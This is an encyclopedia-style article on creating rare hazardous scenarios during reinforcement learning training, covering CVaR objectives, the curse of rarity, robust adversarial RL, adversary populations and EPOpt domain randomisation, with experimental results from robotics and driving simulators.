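# Adversarial generation of rare hazardous scenarios during reinforcement learning training

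## Why does ordinary training miss rare hazards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It adjusts only to what it has experienced, which may not include a sufficiently rare danger. Adversarial generation of rare hazardous scenarios is a family of techniques for creating such dangers deliberately during training. For example, engineers may use a second program to disturb the first, sample bad conditions more often, generate difficult environments, or replay situations in which the learner failed before. Most of the experiments use simulated robots, driving and games, while a smaller number use language models.

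### Agents, episodes and levels

The program that learns is the *agent*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up, in which the agent repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a drive or a game, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. Ordinary training seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

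Nobody can compute that average exactly in an interesting environment, so the agent plays a batch of episodes and the training algorithm uses them to estimate how to change the policy. In *policy gradient* algorithms, the update makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. The gradient is the direction in which the network's parameters have to move to do this. All the information in the update comes from the episodes in the batch.

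Training mostly takes place in a *simulator*, where crashes do no real damage and episodes run quickly. A *level* is one specific choice of the simulator's settings, such as a maze layout, a road scene or a friction value. In the driving experiments in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a level is a track in a racing simulator, and twelve numbers set the position and curvature of the track's waypoints. The *level distribution* gives the probability that each level comes up in training.

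### Measuring the worst episodes

Expected return is a poor objective when one bad episode outweighs many good ones. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The short road takes 8 steps but runs through three hazard cells, and the car crashes in each with probability 0.1, so about 27 percent of drives on it end in a crash. Its expected return is still 20.4, while the safe detour of 26 steps always returns 14, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the short road.

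The usual remedy is to train on a different quantity, *conditional value at risk* or CVaR: the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\,\right]$$

where R is the return and q_α(R) is its α-quantile, the value that a fraction α of episodes fall at or below. With α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of drives count. On the short road every one of those is a crash with a return of −8 or lower, so the detour wins easily. According to Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, people use such measures in safety-critical applications to prevent rare but catastrophic events.

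To train on CVaR, the algorithm again needs an estimate from a batch of episodes. The standard method comes from *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014). The algorithm sorts the N episodes by return, keeps the αN worst, and uses the highest return among them as an estimate of the quantile. It then computes the policy gradient from those episodes alone, weighting each by how far its return falls below the quantile estimate. The update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. Tamar and colleagues warned that the gradient estimate is noisy for small α because it averages over so few episodes.

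### The never-sampled objection

A more basic problem than noise is that the algorithm works from a finite sample, which may contain no catastrophes. CVaR as defined above gives a rare catastrophe its due weight, but it is a property of the true distribution of returns. It is easy to overlook this gap after choosing a cautious objective, which does not ensure that the sample contains any catastrophes.

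With a batch of 400 episodes and α = 1 percent, the estimate uses only the 4 worst episodes. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that a batch contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^400, or about 0.4 percent, which is one batch in 250. In the other 249, the 4 worst episodes are ordinary ones with mediocre results, and the agent learns to do slightly better in those.

If the hazard lowers an episode's score by a million points, it lowers the true CVaR at 1 percent by about 1,000 points, since it makes up a thousandth of the worst hundredth of episodes. On average, one batch in 250 includes the hazard, which lowers that batch's estimate by about 250,000 points and leaves the other 249 unchanged. The average effect over many batches is correct, but the effect in any single batch is far from that average. A run of 300,000 episodes would contain 750 such batches, of which about three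 would include the hazard, and there is a 5 percent chance that none would.

Making the objective stricter does not help. If the designer lowers α to the hazard's own probability, the estimate from 400 episodes depends only on the worst one, which is still an ordinary episode. Löhr and colleagues also give an equivalent definition of CVaR that explains why. CVaR at level α is the lowest average return an opponent could cause by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. At 1 percent, the opponent can make an outcome up to a hundred times as likely. But an outcome missing from the sample has probability zero there, and multiplying by any such factor leaves it at zero.

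Löhr and colleagues write that risk-averse training "can only act on evidence in the data", and they demonstrate this in their grid. They gave the agent a fixed record of past drives, with 1,000 visits to every safe cell and only k visits to each hazard cell, and had it plan the route with the best CVaR under the crash rates in that record. When the record contained no crashes, the estimated crash rate was zero, and the agent drove straight through the hazard. Poor optimisation was not the cause, because the planner found the exact optimum. After four visits to each of the three cells on the short road, there is a 28 percent chance that the record contains no crash in any of them. In a second experiment, on deciding which simulated patients to send home, one risk-averse method avoided catastrophic decisions when the training data included any cases of sepsis, but failed like the ordinary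 method when the data included none.

One remedy is to plan against every crash rate that is still plausible given the record. The highest plausible rate for a cell is 85 percent after one visit without a crash, 21 percent after eight and 9 percent after twenty. An agent that planned this way never crashed, whatever the number of visits. This helps when the danger is somewhere the agent has rarely been. It helps less with a hazard that strikes once in 100,000 times at a junction the agent has crossed thousands of times, because that junction's record looks the same as a harmless junction's.

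Extrapolation is another partial solution. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) use extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails) to fit a curve to all losses above some threshold. They then estimate the far tail from the curve rather than from the few episodes that reach it. They trained neural networks to hedge a financial option against sudden price jumps, optimizing for the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. On ordinary price paths, their policy had the same mean hedging error as a standard CVaR policy. On the most extreme paths, its mean error was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the CVaR policy.

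So milder losses can carry information about severe ones, but only if the severe ones are larger versions of the same kind of event. In that experiment, about one path in forty contained a jump, and even the smallest training set had 50,000 paths, so the agent had seen many jumps and lacked only the largest. A child running out from behind a van is a different kind of event from slightly late braking, so losses from late braking may carry little information about it.

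### How many episodes it takes to see a failure

Testing the finished agent can miss rare failures for the same mathematical reason that training does. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. After 1/p episodes, that chance is still about 37 percent. Uesato and colleagues therefore conclude that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. They give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably sure that it is worth deploying.

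Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3. If n episodes produce no failures, we can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 400 episodes without a failure, this limit is 0.75 percent, which is 750 times the rate of the hazard in the example above.

Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes for each agent. The median agent among their five best fell about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall. People usually test for far less time than they train, so a tester following that practice would most likely have declared the agent free of such failures.

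The bound holds only if the test episodes come from the same distribution as the episodes the agent will meet in use. For example, a million test drives on dry roads without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in snow.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that even when a batch is large enough to contain the rare event, learning is still hard because uninformative data points far outnumber the few informative ones.

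Their argument runs as follows. Each data point contributes something to the gradient estimate. Divide the data into critical events, such as crashes and near misses, and normal events, and suppose that the normal events contribute nothing *on average*. Individually they still contribute: one drive on an empty road pushes the parameters a little one way, the next pushes them back, and these pushes cancel only over a very large sample. Now compare two estimates of the gradient, one from all the data and one in which every normal event counts as zero. Both have the same expected value. But if critical events make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. With one critical event in a million, that is a factor of a million, and one would need a million times as many samples to get the noise down to the same level. (Liu and Feng describe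 the growth as exponential in rarity, which is correct because they define rarity as a logarithm. In terms of plain probability the variance grows as 1/ρ.)

The factor 1/ρ depends on the assumption that the squared contribution of a data point is, on average, as large for normal events as for critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later in training, a crash with a heavy penalty will often contribute much more than an uneventful drive, which makes the disadvantage of using all the data smaller than the theorem states. The effect still goes in the same direction, but its size may differ from 1/ρ.

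Two further factors make the curse of rarity worse for driving. First, crashes alone don't provide enough to learn from. An earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), notes that the agent also needs near misses, because crashes show it what to avoid but not what works. Second, the agent generates fewer critical events to learn from as it becomes safer. An agent as safe as human drivers would have a fatal crash only about once in 100 million miles.

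The humanoid experiments offer weak evidence of this. Uesato and colleagues measured 50 snapshots of an agent from successive points in training. The failure rate did not fall steadily, and the last snapshot was not reliably a good one. They considered this consistent with the idea that training cannot reduce a failure rate when failures almost never occur during training. Some of the unevenness must be measurement noise, however, because they ran 160,000 episodes per snapshot, and an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only once or twice in that many.

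Given the theorem, an obvious remedy is to discard the normal data, which is roughly what dense reinforcement learning does. But discarding data does not add critical events, and if a batch contains none, the filtered estimate is exactly zero and the agent learns nothing from it. Getting more critical events requires changing what the agent encounters, then correcting for that change with importance weights, which scale each sample back to its true probability.

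### Three kinds of hazard

How much such a change can achieve depends on how the hazard relates to the simulator. The racing simulator of Uesato and colleagues has an example of each case.

A *rare hazard* is one that the training distribution can produce, but only with small probability. For example, some random draws of the twelve numbers yield a track with an awkward run of bends where the agent hits the wall. The median of five trained agents hit the wall about once in 1,000 episodes. The arithmetic above applies to hazards like this, and more episodes, or better chosen ones, will eventually find them.

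An *unsampled but expressible hazard* is one that the simulator can represent but that has zero probability under the training distribution. For example, the twelve numbers can describe a track that crosses itself, where a car might turn into the wrong branch, but the track generator rejects all such tracks, so the agent never meets one however long it trains. Reweighting the sampled tracks doesn't help, just as CVaR doesn't, because it can't add tracks that were never sampled. A person or a search process has to propose levels from outside the distribution.

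An *inexpressible hazard* is one that neither the simulator's settings nor an adversary acting inside it can produce. In these experiments the agent drove alone, so no choice of track shape could make a car brake suddenly in front of it, although this is among the most common dangers on a real road.

The designer of the level distribution sets the boundary between the first two kinds of hazard, and can change it. Uesato and colleagues did so by training their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the original distribution, and the failure rate fell roughly twenty-fold. Designers can also make a hazard rarer without intending to. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulated roundabout in which the gaps between cars follow a different distribution from the real ones, so the simulation underestimates how often cars collide. A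 conflict that is rare on the road may then be far rarer in training, or absent from it.

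## How does training against a disturbing adversary make an agent robust?

Engineers can make dangerous conditions common in training by adding a second learner to the simulator and rewarding it when the first one does badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gave this method, known as RARL, its standard form. The *protagonist* is the agent that engineers want to use, and the *adversary* pushes on the protagonist's simulated body during the task.

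### Modelling errors as forces

RARL borrows from H-infinity control, in which engineers design controllers for the worst disturbance within some limit instead of for average conditions. No simulator matches reality exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, or the real robot heavier. Pinto and colleagues observe that such errors act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction, the robot moves as if something pushed against its feet whenever they touch the ground. If its torso weighs a kilogram more, it moves as if a force of 9.8 newtons pulled the torso down and a further force resisted every acceleration. An agent that can handle all such forces in the simulator should therefore also handle the real floor and torso.

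A learning adversary concentrates on the sequences of pushes that make the protagonist fail. Trying every possible sequence is impractical because the push can change at every time step, which makes the number of sequences enormous. Engineers could instead vary every property that might differ during training, but Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list them all.

An adversary can help with the shortage of rare events in training. If a robot falls only after a rare run of slips, an adversary that has learned to cause the fall can do so in most episodes, giving the protagonist many falls to learn from.

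### The game and the training loop

At every time step both players observe the state of the simulation and choose an action, and the simulator computes the next state from the two actions together. If the protagonist receives reward r, the adversary receives −r, which makes the game *zero-sum*. Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. The target is

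$$R^{*} = \max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\, R(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\nu}\,\max_{\mu}\, R(\mu,\nu)$$

The inner minimum in the first expression is a given protagonist's return against the adversary that hurts it most. The outer maximum selects the protagonist whose worst return is highest. The second expression has the same value, so it doesn't matter which player commits first. A pair of policies that reaches this value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. No adversary with the same powers can then push the protagonist's expected return below R*.

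*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. A simulated robot has infinitely many of both, and exact solution methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so RARL only approximates the equilibrium. Both policies start random. The algorithm trains the protagonist against a fixed adversary for several rounds, then trains the adversary against the fixed protagonist for several rounds, and repeats. The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist facing a fixed adversary could memorise its pushes.

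### What the first experiments found

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. The adversary pushed different body parts in each task. The returns below are from each method's best policy, tested without disturbance.

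| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link body in liquid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2D (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

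RARL's best policies were clearly better on two tasks and slightly worse on two. But averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four harder tasks. On Hopper, the best policies were nearly equal and RARL's results varied much less between runs, so the gain came mostly from fewer runs ending in a poor policy.

For the second test, Pinto and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies withstood the new adversary better, which is unsurprising because they had trained against the same type of push.

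A harder test of the theory was to take policies trained with one mass and one friction value and run them with others. Ordinary policies lost much of their return when friction changed, while RARL policies lost less. RARL policies also performed better when mass changed, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah they did better under most combinations of changed mass and friction. On Hopper, the adversary had pushed only the foot during training, whereas the test changed the mass of the torso, so the protagonist had not simply practiced under the test conditions.

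The adversary's learned behaviour was easy to interpret. When the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the hopper was on the ground, the adversary lifted it slightly, which reduced its grip as a slippery floor would. This matches the theory that a force can imitate such a floor.

The ordinary policies had trained without any disturbance, so these results don't show whether the benefit came from a *learned* adversary or from being pushed at all. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, compared RARL with training against random pushes on two balancing tasks. With a single pole on a cart, RARL did better. With two linked poles, which are harder to balance, random pushes did better when the test force was absent or moderate and under eight of nine combinations of masses. RARL did better there only under strong test forces.

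### Does the adversary's strength set a CVaR level?

Pinto and colleagues also connect RARL to CVaR. Their ideal objective is the average return over the worst fraction α of possible physics. EPOpt, covered in the next section, estimates this average by sampling simulator settings. RARL has no α, but Pinto and colleagues argue that the limit on the adversary's force takes its place, so a stronger adversary means training on a lower percentile.

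The link between the adversary's force and α in CVaR is a heuristic, and "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) offers no theorem for it. The two match when the adversary has no force and α = 1, since both then reduce to ordinary training. Otherwise they differ, because α limits how much more likely a bad outcome can become, while RARL limits only the force of each push.

Suppose that wind gusts are independent from one time step to the next, and that one step in 740 brings a gust of more than 3 newtons from the left. An adversary with a force limit slightly above 3 newtons can imitate one such gust. It can also imitate two in a row, which would happen naturally about once in 550,000 tries, or a hundred in a row, which has a natural probability of around 10⁻²⁸⁷. RARL also assigns no probabilities to disturbances, so the force limit doesn't correspond to any percentile.

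The difference has an advantage. Unlike CVaR, RARL can reach some unsampled but expressible hazards, provided that the adversary's pushes can produce them.

The analogy between α and the force limit fails when α is very small and the force limit is very large. As α shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst case, which the protagonist can still try to improve, but a large enough force limit makes the task impossible and leaves nothing to learn. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that very large forces make learning unstable well before the task becomes impossible.

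A correspondence of this type does exist for *exponential utility*, a risk measure different from CVaR, in which the weight of a loss grows exponentially with its size. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on this equivalence, under which the equilibrium of an adversarial game gives the policy that maximises exponential utility. The paper's analysis covers only linear systems with quadratic costs.

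Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that an adversary which merely lowers expected return will find catastrophes at all. It could do well by slowing a car down all the time without ever crashing it. They therefore gave both players an explicit interest in risk. Several neural networks estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the return that should follow from it, and the variance between their estimates serves as the measure of risk:

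$$\hat{Q}_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_P), \qquad \hat{Q}_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_A)$$

The protagonist avoids actions on which the networks disagree, and the adversary seeks them out. The two take turns fully controlling a car in a racing simulator, because a single bad action seldom causes a crash and the adversary needs several in a row. The penalty for a crash is also far larger than the reward for a moment of good driving. Agents trained this way crashed substantially less often than agents trained without an adversary. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of danger, though. Networks can disagree about a harmless situation because they were trained on little data about it, and they can all predict that a dangerous situation is safe if their training data includes no case of it going wrong.

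### When the adversary is too strong

Pushing a robot over is often easier than keeping it upright. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary then wins every episode, and the protagonist gets no signal about which actions work. When Pan and colleagues introduced their adversary at the start of training, the protagonist could not earn any reward, so they first let it learn basic driving without the adversary.

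Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found further problems when a simulated car had to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration. Some protagonists became so cautious that they drove badly, and others failed early and never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the largest disturbance it could at all times, because that is nearly always its best move in a zero-sum game, so the protagonist learned to handle only maximal disturbances.

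Their remedy was to make the game no longer zero-sum by giving the adversary a bonus at every step where it kept its disturbance below a set limit. While the protagonist is weak, the adversary can make it fail with small disturbances and still collect the bonus. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to cause failures, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

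The bonus was not enough by itself. Ma and colleagues tested four adversarial methods, with and without the bonus, and most of the resulting agents drove less safely and less efficiently than one trained without an adversary. The only agent that did well overall was trained with both the bonus and fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. That agent never left the road, even when a new adversary was trained specifically against it, and it lost only a little efficiency.

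*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also abandons the zero-sum game but puts the restrictions on the driving agent. The adversary distorts what the agent observes and earns reward for collision risk. The agent must keep its estimated collision risk low when the observations are clean, and choose similar actions whether or not they are distorted. These restrictions are meant to keep training against attacks from making the agent drive strangely in normal traffic.

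*LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) adjusts the adversary's level automatically. The designer sets an acceptable loss of performance, and the algorithm strengthens the disturbances only up to that limit. The adversary attacks the accuracy of the agent's learned model of the world. Because the method avoids excessive disturbances, Kobayashi could use it on a physical four-legged robot, which learned to adapt its gait to external forces from less than two hours of real-world data.

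Lee and Lee's method changes what the adversary maximises. The usual target is the protagonist's total cost (the negative of its return). Theirs is the ratio of that cost to the total squared force the adversary has used:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here c is the cost at each step, w is the adversary's force, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the adversary doubles the force of every push, the denominator quadruples, so doubling helps it only if the cost more than quadruples. The protagonist still tries to lower its cost.

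Lee and Lee trained 20 agents with each method, removed the adversary, and tested the agents under a constant sideways force. On the two linked poles, their method had the lowest cost at every force level. At a force of 4, its average cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for RARL, and the poles fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with at least 54 percent for each of the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, most of this advantage disappeared. The average cost was 7.29 with their method and 8.01 with RARL, and the poles fell in 78 percent of episodes even with their method.

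On the easier single pole, the new method did worse than RARL. Its cost without any test force was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for training with no disturbance. At a force of 6, the costs were 34.1, 28.5 and 28.8 respectively. So the ratio seems to help where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage, although two tasks are weak evidence. The tests also used a constant force instead of the worst possible one, and Lee and Lee say that their ratio does not formally guarantee robustness.

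### Instability in the simplest case

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that alternating updates can fail even without noisy data or neural networks. They studied *linear-quadratic* problems, the simplest standard case in control theory, and gave both players exact gradients.

In their example the state is a single number x, which changes according to

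$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

where u is the protagonist's action and w the adversary's. The cost at each step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The protagonist wants this to be low and the adversary wants it to be high, so the last term is a price that the adversary pays for its disturbance. Each player reacts in proportion to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Every step then multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, x grows without limit.

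With K = −4.6 and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If K stays fixed while the adversary improves, the factor reaches 1 when L rises to about 2.47. At that point the adversary's penalty is 12.6x² per step, but the protagonist's part of the cost is 22.2x², so the adversary still gains by making x larger. It drives the system into instability, the cost becomes infinite, and training cannot continue.

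A better starting policy avoids this first failure. With K = −6.6, the adversary's penalty for destabilising the system would exceed its gain, and it settles at L = −2.56. But if the algorithm then holds L fixed and improves the protagonist for long enough, the system still becomes unstable. The protagonist minimises an objective from which the adversary's penalty is subtracted. With L fixed, that penalty is 13.6x² per step, while at K = −3 the protagonist's own part of the objective is only 10x². The protagonist can therefore lower the total without limit by making x grow. The resulting policy exploits the fixed L and is useless as a controller.

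Zhang and colleagues also proved that one procedure keeps the system stable and converges to the equilibrium. It starts from a policy that no adversary can profitably destabilise, changes the protagonist one small step at a time, and lets the adversary adapt fully after each step. If an adversary can profitably destabilise the starting policy, a preliminary stage reduces how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. After this stage, even the example that began at K = −4.6 converged with simple alternating updates.

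However, the protagonist must be able to withstand the worst adversary before the game begins, so the game improves a robust policy instead of creating one. The proof also covers only linear systems. For neural networks, researchers rely on practical remedies such as *UACER* (2025), which estimates returns with several parallel networks to try to make training converge more reliably.

### Overfitting to one adversary

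Even when training converges, the protagonist may have learned to beat only one adversary. Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always blows from the north at a certain point, the robot learns to lean north there, and without the wind it may topple. The robot needs to learn that a strong wind could come from either side.

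A minimax equilibrium may require the adversary to choose at random between whole strategies, such as steady north wind in some episodes and steady south wind in others. The usual neural-network adversary can't do this because it only adds random noise at each step. The noise cancels out over an episode, so the protagonist never faces a steady wind from an unpredictable direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several adversaries at once and drew one at random for each episode. Each adversary starts from different random parameters and learns only from the episodes it took part in. If the protagonist specialises against one adversary, the others can exploit the resulting weakness.

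One test for overfitting swapped adversaries between separate training runs. Protagonists trained against a single adversary earned high returns against their own adversary and very low returns against those from other runs. Protagonists trained against three adversaries did well against all of them. The usual training curve would not have shown the overfitting, because it records only the protagonist's results against its own adversary.

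They then tested the agents on robots with altered friction on individual body parts. The table gives average rewards. Its last column is for agents trained with *domain randomisation*, which here means drawing mass and friction at random from a fixed range during training.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
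| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Using a population of adversaries made a large difference on Hopper and a small one elsewhere. On Ant, five adversaries were no better than one. Adding adversaries leaves fewer episodes for each, and in a separate experiment on Hopper the results stopped improving after three adversaries. Domain randomisation did best on two robots but badly on Half-Cheetah, where the agent concentrated on low-friction settings at the expense of the rest.

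Training against a population of adversaries requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that averaging over all of them neglects the worst cases, while training only against the worst makes the agent too pessimistic. They instead train against the worst k of m adversaries. This amounts to CVaR with α = k/m, taken over adversaries instead of episodes, so unlike RARL it has an explicit percentile.

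To test it, they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. On Half-Cheetah, their method scored 0.52 (higher is better), compared with 0.24 for the population method, 0.19 for RARL and 0.16 for ordinary training. On Walker2d, it scored 0.68, and the others scored between 0.34 and 0.36. Their theoretical case is weaker. One theorem is meant to show that a modest number of adversaries is enough, but it gives only a minimum group size, so a very large group might still be needed. A second theorem does give a sufficient number, but it assumes that randomly drawn adversaries land close to the worst one often enough.

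### People choose what the adversary can do

In all these experiments, a person decided in advance what the adversary could affect and how strongly. Pinto and colleagues chose which body parts the adversary could act on. Vinitsky and colleagues let the adversary alter the robot's movements by up to a quarter of their maximum. They suspect that a single adversary worked better for Pinto and colleagues than for them because Pinto and colleagues chose the body parts carefully. Even with Kobayashi's self-adjusting adversary, the designer sets the maximum strength.

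An adversary that is too powerful can be as harmful as one that is too weak. Dong and colleagues describe a helicopter controller trained against an adversary that can set physically impossible conditions. Learning to handle those conditions makes the controller perform worse in real flight.

The choice also determines which hazards can appear. Pinto and colleagues suggest giving adversaries "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction of the floor, but someone has to think of each power and build it into the simulator. In the lane-changing experiments of Ma and colleagues, the adversary could disturb the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20 percent of their maximum, and there were no other vehicles on the road. The adversary therefore could not learn to make another car cut in, however long it trained.

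## What is gained by training on the worst of many randomised simulators?

Engineers can train the agent in many simulators that differ in mass, friction and other properties, instead of adding an adversary to one simulator. This method, domain randomisation, beat adversaries on two of the three robots in the population experiments. At the start of each episode, the program draws a level from the level distribution, and the agent usually can't observe which level it is in.

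*Push the Limit* (2026) trains a sprinting humanoid in a way typical of current practice. The training includes mass changes of up to 5 kilograms and, every 5 to 10 seconds, a sudden change in the robot's velocity of up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. The benefit of randomisation may show only on hardware. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as those trained with it, but on the physical robot they caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

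The usual objective is the average return over all levels, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An agent can achieve a good average and still fail every time on a few levels.

### One batch of EPOpt

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) replaced the average with CVaR, so that only the worst fraction α of simulators counts (the paper writes ε for α). *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) later ran the algorithm with 100 simulators per batch.

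The program draws 100 levels, for example 100 hoppers with different torso sizes, and runs the current policy for one episode in each. It keeps the 10 episodes with the lowest returns, and a standard policy gradient algorithm updates the policy as if those 10 were the whole batch. The program then repeats the process with 100 new levels.

Each of the worst 10 episodes supplies a tenth of the data for the update, instead of the hundredth it would supply with ordinary randomisation. If the hopper does badly with large torsos, most of the 10 will have large torsos, and the policy should improve there. Another kind of simulator then gives the lowest returns, and the selection shifts to it. There is no second network to train, so the adversary can't become too strong or too specialised.

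The selection is approximate because the objective concerns levels with a low *expected* return, while the algorithm ranks single episodes. An easy level with an unlucky start can therefore be among the worst 10.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that learning was unstable when α was small from the start. Early updates then mostly make bad actions less likely, when the policy still has to find good ones. They therefore trained on all episodes for the first 100 updates and on only the worst ones for the next 100.

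### Results on the hopper and half-cheetah

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia in their main experiments. Each property followed a bell curve cut off at both ends. Torso mass, for example, averaged 6 and stayed between 3 and 9. Each batch had 240 levels, so the worst tenth contained 24 episodes.

They began with torso mass alone. Policies trained on a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell over. The EPOpt policy did well across the whole range. They then varied all four properties and tested the hopper on a grid of settings, with these returns:

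| Training data | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| All episodes (α = 1) | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Worst half | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Worst fifth | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Worst tenth | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean return. Training on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return of about 2500 means the hopper moves forward for the whole episode without falling. More than a quarter of the test results were below that mark with randomisation alone (α = 1), compared with between 5 and 10 percent after training on the worst tenth.

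Training on only the worst twentieth, which leaves 12 episodes per update, barely improved the 5th percentile and lowered the other figures. So a smaller α isn't necessarily safer, even for levels within the range.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the half-cheetah policy trained on the worst tenth performed well throughout the level distribution, which included torso masses from 3 to 9 and friction from 0.3 to 0.7.

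In another experiment, every training hopper had a torso mass of 6, while friction, damping and inertia varied. The resulting policy still handled a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied in training. One plausible reason is that a heavier torso and stiffer or heavier joints have similar effects on how the robot responds to its motors. The baseline was a policy trained in one simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the worst tenth contributed anything beyond the randomisation.

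### Adapting the levels to the target

EPOpt can also correct its level distribution with data from the system on which the agent will run. The agent tries its current policy there, and the program calculates how probable the observed movements would have been under each candidate level. Bayes' rule gives the new distribution:

$$P(p \mid \tau) \propto L(\tau \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here p is a level, τ is the recorded episode, P(p) is the level's old probability, and L is the probability of the recorded movements on that level. The program then trains the policy on the new distribution and repeats the process.

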